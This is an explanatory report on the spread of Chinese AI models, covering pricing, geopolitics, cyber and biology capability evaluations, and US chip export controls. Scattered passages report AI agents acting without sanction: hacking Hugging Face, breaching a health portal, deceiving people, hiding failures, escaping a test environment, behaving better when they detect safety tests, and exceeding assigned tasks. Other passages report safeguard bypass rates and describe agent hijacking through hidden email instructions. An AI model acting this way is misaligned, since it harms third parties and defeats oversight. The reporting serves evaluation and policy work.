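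Saudi Arabia seems to accept a foreign-made model as long as the finished version runs inside the country. South Korea is stricter about what counts as a national model. It eliminated the internet company Naver from its state-backed programme for using components of Qwen, according to The Tribune.

### What a million support chats cost

Suppose the shop in Jakarta grows into a large online retailer and handles a million customer support chats. Each chat uses 2,000 input tokens, including the customer's question and the shop's instructions to the model, and 500 output tokens. One model costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, while another costs $2 and $10. These prices are illustrative, and actual prices change often.

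| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion input tokens | $280 | $4,000 |
| 500 million output tokens | $140 | $5,000 |
| Total | $420 | $9,000 |

The more expensive model costs about 21 times as much, which is a realistic gap. The Rockbridge study found that output prices for comparable top models were about 34 times those of Chinese models. But the gap shrank to about fourfold when the study compared the cost of running a full set of benchmark tests, The Korea Times reports.

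The most likely explanation is that the cheaper models used more tokens. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and sellers generally charge for this text as output. For the retailer, the cheaper model would have to produce about 14 times as much output as the other before the cost gap narrowed to fourfold. That is unlikely for a question about a late parcel, but quite possible for a difficult programming task. The price advantage of a Chinese model therefore depends a lot on the task.

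Cost per completed task is a better guide than price per token. Z.ai, citing the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts its main GLM models at about $0.20 per task and GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.045. These are averages over one set of test tasks, so a retailer would have to try the models on its own chats to estimate its costs.

Lower quality can easily cancel out the saving. The cheaper model saves the retailer $8,580. If a human agent costs $1 for each chat the model fails to resolve, 8,580 extra failures (less than 1% of the chats) would use up the whole saving.

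Hosting costs are another reason to use an API, whose price includes the machines and the staff who run them. A business that downloads the weights pays no fee per token but has to buy or rent chips, which cost money even when idle. That usually makes sense only for a business with steady demand, a small model or a strong reason to keep its data local.

Some customers care a lot about price while others barely notice it, probably because of how much they use the models. A small shop with 5,000 chats a month would pay about $2 for the cheaper model and $45 for the better one, and might reasonably choose the better one. A start-up with millions of users cannot ignore the difference. The Tribune reports that an official at a Korean start-up said the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek "for services with high user traffic".

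### Reasons other than price

Price is the most convincing explanation for the use of Chinese APIs, because they offer few of the other advantages that people claim for Chinese models. In particular, a Chinese API gives the customer no more control than an American one.

Control is a much better reason for downloading weights. Pieter Stek, who teaches at a business school in Kuala Lumpur, argues in Fulcrum that governments can run open models themselves without sending sensitive data abroad. They can also retrain the models to remove political bias and suit local customs. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, which gave other governments another reason to keep their own copies.

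This kind of control has limits, because a ministry's copy of Qwen may slowly fall behind now that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed. The Rockbridge report similarly warned Korean developers that a provider they rely on might change its licence or stop releasing new versions.

Language support is a weaker reason to choose a Chinese model in particular. Qwen supports 119 languages, which is a useful start, but developers can also train Google's open models further in Malay or Arabic, and AI Singapore has used both Qwen and Google's models. It probably matters more that developers can get weights in a convenient size, under a licence that allows commercial use. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, according to Fortune, from small ones that run on modest hardware to very large systems.

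In Rockbridge's survey of 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies, 80.2% named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models, while 31.3% named performance and quality. Downloading the weights addresses much of the concern about leaks, which may be why Chinese models are popular with Korean developers even though Chinese chatbots are not popular with the public.

Chinese censorship seems to matter less to businesses. In *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology website VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that business users are more likely to ask a model about an order or a subscription than about Taiwan. He was describing Western companies, but a retailer in Jakarta would probably feel the same. The argument applies less to a school or a news service.

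Governments also want to avoid depending on one great power. This motive is easy to see in official statements but much harder to find in what companies buy. The Alteredverse engineers chose Claude for code and Qwen for characters because they thought each did its job better, which left them with one American and one Chinese supplier.

### The American worry and the regional reply

Many people in Washington see the spread of Chinese models as a loss of American influence. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned other countries that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", ChinaFile reports. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for spreading American systems and standards throughout the world.

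Lee describes how cheap models could lead to political power. Chinese companies enter a market early with products that are good enough, and they accept low profits to grow. They train local engineers, sign up local partners and sell models together with data centres and loans. Once enough businesses depend on these products, Chinese companies can set the technical standards, and newcomers find it expensive to compete. Lee compares this to China's rise in solar panels and electric cars. He fears that the United States could build the best AI and still lose influence over the region's rules. Google, which sells competing models and cloud services, sponsored the research.

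Lee's argument about dependence is strongest for cloud services. INDONET has built Alibaba's services into its own products and would have to redo that work to leave. The argument is weaker for open weights, because a developer can often replace one downloaded model with another. Lee treats open models as part of the same plan to create dependence, but he doesn't show that switching away from them is especially hard.

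Southeast Asian governments mostly say they do not want to choose between China and the United States. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, welcomed China's AI governance initiative and also adopted a joint statement on safe AI with the United States, though neither document requires much of anyone. Lee concedes that warnings about a Chinese trap will not persuade countries that fear missing out on AI altogether, and points out that many of them also want to guard against American demands.

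Southeast Asian countries differ widely in their approach to Chinese technology. According to Lee, Singapore can choose its partners and tends to prefer Western ones for important systems. Vietnam and the Philippines see China as a military threat and are warier of its technology than Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar already depend heavily on China and have few alternatives. SEA-LION's use of Qwen is more consistent with Singapore's preference than it first appears, because a copy of the weights on a Singaporean server creates less dependence on China than a Chinese telecom network would.

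China and the United States are each building an organisation to win these countries over. Lim and Wen describe China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as part of an effort to present AI as an international public good. Many analysts see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Countries with strong ties to both powers may prefer doing business with both to joining one side. Southeast Asia has drawn billions of dollars in promised data centre investment partly by presenting itself as neutral, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*.

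Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that most users in the region care less about which country has the best model than about whether they can afford a model, use it in their own language and rely on it to stay available. They also need to be able to switch suppliers, because a cheap trial can become an expensive commitment once a public agency has built its records and daily work around one supplier. By that reasoning, a hospital in Manila would have as much reason to worry about an American API it could not replace as about a Chinese one.

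## What these models can do and how well they are safeguarded

A government's inability to test or stop a model matters more if the model can help someone do serious harm. British and American government laboratories have tested several of the main Chinese models, mostly for their ability to break into computers. They found that the models were some months behind the best American ones and rarely refused to help with an attack.

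Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy keeps those refusals until someone retrains it to remove them. A company that hosts a model can also add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, but a downloaded copy does not include them. Most of the government tests used copies that the developer did not host, so they could have missed protections that the programmer in Jakarta would encounter on the paid API.

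### The gap with American models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The American models solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. All seven models are now out of date.

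In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It based this estimate on item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the scores that best fit the test results, rescales them, and checks when American models reached the same ability score. Each additional 200 points on its scale roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

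DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek could hardly have trained the model on.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and it chooses what to test. But it has also published results that favour the Chinese companies, such as its finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. British testers have reached broadly similar conclusions, although Britain is a close American ally and hardly neutral.

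The most detailed British study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded beginner could typically solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest were for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

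AISI also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when it was new. The study's headline gap of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

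Unlike most real networks, this one had no people or software defending it. AISI also warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its results. The results don't show, for example, how far behind these models are in biology or in writing Arabic.

The Chinese models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro failed by chance, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

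Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the attack on the same network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most serious possible result is running the model's own code on the target. K3 never did this, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

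The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 little about advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on an accusation that Kratsios has a political interest in making.

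In July, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the big improvement in hacking that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

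Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also found GLM-5.3 much better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no stake in a Chinese or American developer, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

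Chinese models can even outperform US models on narrower tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a November 2026 comparison in which the Israeli company A Security had models look for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested. The comparison included no Anthropic models, and A Security ran it inside its own four-agent system, which may have suited some models better than others.

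The overall gap may now be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, as developers lose access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' answers. The article cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate may not conflict with the four-month figure, which is specifically about hacking.

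### Downloaded copies and the paid API

A regulator in Jakarta or Riyadh would want to know what local customers can get from the service they pay for. The main government tests show only part of this, because of how the testers ran the models.

| Test | Model | Who ran the model | Did it refuse hacking tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, on cloud servers | CAISI did not test refusals |
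| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, from downloaded weights | It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | A host other than the developer | V4-Pro occasionally did |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | A host with access before the public release of the weights | Its safeguards did not stop the tests |

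CAISI warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially for safeguards. To compare refusals, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but GLM-5.2 without any. That comparison is fair for a business choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American API, but it could be unfair to Z.ai if the business is choosing between two APIs.

The Kimi K3 test probably comes closest to what an API customer would experience. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights were public, so they must have used a hosted copy. They say the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run, but they don't say who the host was or whether it applied the same filters as Moonshot's paid service. If it did, those filters let through requests to develop attacks.

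There seems to be no published comparison of how the same model behaves on a company's Chinese and overseas APIs. Its behavior could easily differ, since a seller can change its filters for each region without changing the model. A host government could check for differences fairly cheaply by sending the same few hundred questions to Alibaba's Beijing and Singapore services, if it could open an account on each. It would have to repeat the test regularly, because Alibaba could change either service at any time.

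### What the developers disclose

Chinese developers have published very little that could fill this gap. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found model-specific results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

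SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's test results to its other sizes and versions, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, so the percentage looks worse than it otherwise might. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies, and it stresses that the developers may have run tests without publishing them.

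A more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three dangers SemiAnalysis considered most serious: hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

DeepSeek says it evaluates its models' safety and has people attack them to find weaknesses. But this is a general policy, which a customer can't use to check a particular model. Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

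Z.ai was more open about GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published hacking scores and gave selected security companies early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking. The two-week delay gave defenders a small head start, but anyone could download the model afterwards. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, rated Z.ai more transparent than other Chinese companies.

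Chinese institutions run their own tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has had a safety benchmark since April 2024 and launched a new round of evaluations in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. That probably gives it better access to the models than foreign testers have, but it also makes the companies partners in their own assessment. In 2025, ChinAI compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and judged CAICT's clearly the most regularly updated.

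The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of roughly 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* found the study's conclusions similar to those of Western laboratories. This agreement supports the Western tests, because the Shanghai researchers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of Chinese models.

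Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result, which is a problem for all of these testers. Neo Research, a Singapore group, found that Chinese models are learning to detect safety tests, although Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score it recorded, nearly 80% (The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Good results on refusals are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones, since a model is unlikely to behave worse because it has recognised a safety test.

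### Hacking

Hacking is the harm with the strongest evidence. Several independent groups have shown that these models can carry out at least parts of an attack, and that their refusals do little to prevent it. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used well-known tricks to get around its training. But it never refused when the testers gave it a technical job with no sign of bad intent, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack. A security engineer might give a model the same job to check her own company's software, so a model that refused such jobs would also refuse honest customers.

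GLM-5.3 seems no better protected. Irregular reported that it refused none of the offensive tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast. American safeguards can also be broken. AISI could get round the protections of every system it had tested in two years of work, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

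There is less evidence that criminals have used Chinese models to do serious damage. The best-known case is from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model to run a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which relied on public reports. The committee produced its report jointly with the House's China committee, and the chairmen want to restrict Chinese models.

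DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the attacker used its API, but it could not have stopped the attacker from using a downloaded copy. An American model might have worked just as well for the break-ins, if the attacker could have got past its safeguards.

Some of the most alarming incidents involving American models in 2026 happened without a criminal directing them. OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face on their own in July, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the same month, describes how agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during an AISI test. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some of their filters.

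Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, but found no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control. Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) links to a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment. The two accounts may be compatible, because an operator can still be able to shut down an agent that has left its test environment. American developers have had the more serious known accidents, possibly because their models are more capable or because they and outside investigators disclose more.

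Better hacking models also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the OpenAI attack, according to The Decoder. A hospital in Manila with little money for security might benefit from a cheap Chinese model that finds flaws in its systems, provided the hospital can fix them before an attacker uses the same model to find them.

### Biological weapons

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

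The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a second evaluation of GLM-5.2, by the research group SaferAI. In it, the model refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Neither study shows that a person could make a weapon with the model's help. Much of the difficulty is in the laboratory work, and a confident but wrong answer could set an attacker back. But the results show that a government worried about this danger can't rely on GLM-5.2's refusals to prevent it.

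An API seller could reduce the risk by adding a filter for biology questions. A host country could ask Z.ai's Singapore company whether it has such a filter. That would be more useful than another test of the downloaded weights.

### Customer data

South Korea's privacy regulator has shown that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to another company without telling them. This is strong evidence about one app at one time, but it provides little information about the other sellers.

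An outsider can also trick a model into leaking data. If the shop in Jakarta lets its support tool read emails and look up orders, someone could send an email with hidden instructions to forward other customers' addresses, and the model might follow them. Researchers call this agent hijacking. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendars and documents.

None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than the other open models against attacks CAISI tailored to each model, though not as long as the American closed models. The shop would probably be safer with GLM-5.2 than with most open models. Whichever model it buys, it would be safer still if its tool could look up only the order of the customer who is asking.

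Agents can also cause problems by doing more than their user asked. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned task at least 4.5% of the time, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. In a business, an agent that behaves this way could open files its task doesn't require.

### Political censorship

There is good evidence that some Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's views, but how much they do so depends heavily on the language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

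A business in Riyadh that uses the model in Arabic therefore has little reason to worry about this, at least with that model. The result matters more in Malaysia and Singapore, where many people read Chinese. CAISI did not test Malay, Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, so the effect in most of Southeast Asia is unknown.

CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers", says CAISI's five reports on Chinese models found "deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party (CNAS, 2026). That description is too strong for Kimi K2 Thinking in English or Arabic, though it may fit DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese, the most heavily censored model CAISI had tested. CAISI's measure is also limited, because CAISI chose the questions and the talking points, and because a model that avoided a subject altogether might score well while leaving the user uninformed.

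A seller's filters could make censorship worse on an API than in a downloaded copy.

### Military use

Public evidence is weakest for military use. Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that the US government considers a security or foreign policy risk. An annex of the House Homeland Security Committee's report covers Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. If Z.ai is connected to the Chinese military, a foreign defence ministry would have good reason to avoid its API, because Z.ai could learn something from the ministry's requests even if it kept no text.

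Customers in Southeast Asia or the Middle East could use Chinese models for military purposes without anyone outside noticing. Z.ai's terms forbid military use of its API, but an army can download GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that has no such ban.

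## Where the models run and how US chip controls reach them

Nvidia makes most of the best AI chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Chinese developers have therefore rented them in other countries to train models and answer customers' requests. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for much of this renting. The rule is the closest the United States has come to controlling Chinese models sold by API, although it applies only to the hardware, not the models.

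### How renting came to seem legal

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS, the US export control office, restricted exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Companies in China could no longer import Nvidia's A100 chip, but they could still use A100s in other countries. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

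BIS was in a poor position to object, because it had exempted rented computing from its rules in January 2009 and confirmed the exemption in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the chip controls introduced a year earlier. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 embargoed countries (Country Group D:5), including Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

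Under the 2023 US rules, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba could no longer buy Nvidia H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. It was much less clear whether a Malaysian company that bought H100s and rented them to Alibaba had bought them "for" Alibaba. In *All In*, the research firm Rhodium Group described the rules as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service".

The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power the middle tier could import. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were all in that tier, each with a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

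On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. In new guidance published at the same time, BIS warned chip sellers to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Many companies reasonably took this to mean that ordinary commercial renting was fine.

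In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let companies apply to sell the H200, a close relative of the H100, to China itself. Yet on 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the 2023 control still applied to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS added that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had.

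By that summer, ByteDance needed a licence to buy an H100 for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. It could perhaps buy an H200 for use in China if BIS approved the sale, and it could apparently rent either chip in Malaysia without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

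### Chinese computing in Malaysia and Singapore

The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia was already adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years. That was about as much as all of Meta's data centres had at the beginning of 2024. Patel thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of it through American cloud providers such as Oracle. His estimate can't be checked against official figures, because there are none on who rents the capacity.

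Trade figures are consistent with such renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the world's top importers of advanced American AI chips as Chinese demand fell, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But the figures would look the same if smugglers later moved the chips to China, so imports alone can't show how much renting there was.

The Irish Times reported that in 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Engineers from an unnamed Chinese company reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, intending to build models on American chips there and take them home (Mondaq's *Post-Recission*). The models would have been easier to carry than the data, since even the weights of Kimi K3 take up only 1.56 terabytes. US chip controls do not apply to a file once it has left the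 data centre.

Unlike training, serving customers requires chips indefinitely. Losing rented chips halfway through training delays a model, but a developer that loses the chips behind its Singapore API has to find others quickly or turn customers away, as Moonshot did when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity. Renting chips near customers shortens response times and can help with local rules on where data may go. Chinese companies would therefore have some reason to use Southeast Asian data centres even if they could buy every chip they wanted at home.

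### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. It is an "interim final rule", which took effect on publication, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still change it.

Under that section, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves one between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre covered by the rule. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States that give companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of how much calculation a chip can do, and the threshold applies to the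 chips' combined TPP.

The rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, even if they are based elsewhere. Z.ai, for example, sells its API through a Singapore company with an ultimate parent in China, so the rule covers any computing power that the Singapore company rents. A developer also can't avoid the rule by having someone else rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule applies to computing provided "to or for" a covered company, and BIS explains that this includes a customer outside China that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

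Splitting the chips between buildings does little to avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough. It is less clear whether BIS adds together the computing power used by all the Chinese customers at one site. The rule's background section refers to computing power for "an entity", but WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. If WilmerHale's reading is right, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each in the same data centre would together exceed the limit.

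US controls also apply to chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator imported 2,000 H100s for local universities and now wants to rent them to Alibaba, it needs a US licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though the chips don't move. An operator that had nothing to do with the original import would need one too.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift, or define the "significant" amount of computing that triggers the deadline, although BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

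Chip sellers must also find out about their customers' customers. A company selling servers to a data centre in Johor, for example, must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the embargoed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

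BIS made one real exception, for "commercial recommender systems" that choose which products or posts to show people. ByteDance can rent chips to rank TikTok videos if the supplier files a report with BIS. But the system must do nothing else, and one that generates new text or images does not qualify, so ByteDance could not use the same chips for TikTok during the day and its Doubao models at night. An outsider would find it hard to detect such a switch, because both jobs run on the same machines.

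Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them there. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to reach prohibited buyers. It will review applications case by case, taking into account how well each country controls its own exports and how much it cooperates with US enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

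Recipients with an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier reports each month who received which chips. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can. Amazon would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent enough of those chips to Alibaba, because that section has no exception for American operators. The section doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported, so its text doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents an H100 in Virginia.

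### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. BIS's formula multiplies 989 by 16, which gives 15,824 TPP per chip, so 758 H100s are just under the 12,000,000 TPP limit and 759 exceed it. The National Law Review uses 15,832 TPP per chip, which puts 758 just over. Either way, the limit is about 95 servers with eight H100s each. With Nvidia's newer B300, only 223 chips are needed to reach it.

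The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a customer could have received more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers use only about one megawatt before cooling.

It is also low for training a leading model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, a company could stay under the threshold and train a model like V3 on 758 chips in about 153 days. It could also train someone else's open model further on local-language text. Training a model as large as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 on that many chips would probably take far too long to be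 worthwhile.

However, 758 chips can answer a large volume of requests. DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in late February 2025, it used an average of 1,814 H800s to serve its V3 and R1 models, processing 608 billion input tokens and producing 168 billion output tokens. At the same rate per chip, 758 chips would process about 254 billion input tokens and produce about 70 billion output tokens a day.

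Each of the Jakarta retailer's support chats uses 2,000 input and 500 output tokens. At that rate, 758 chips could handle roughly 127 million chats a day, enough for almost half of Indonesia's population to have one.

That estimate generously assumes that the company runs its chips as well as DeepSeek does and has similar traffic. More than half of DeepSeek's input tokens were repeated text that its system had already processed, which saved a lot of computing. Newer models are also often larger and produce longer outputs. If a model needed five times as much computing per token and wrote 5,000 output tokens per chat instead of 500, the same chips could handle about 2.8 million chats a day. That would still be plenty for most businesses, but not for a popular API serving several countries.

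TPP is a rough measure of serving capacity because it doesn't account for memory. Generating text often depends more on how quickly a chip can read the model's weights from memory than on how fast it calculates. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so a Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold could serve more customers with 757 H200s than with 757 H100s.

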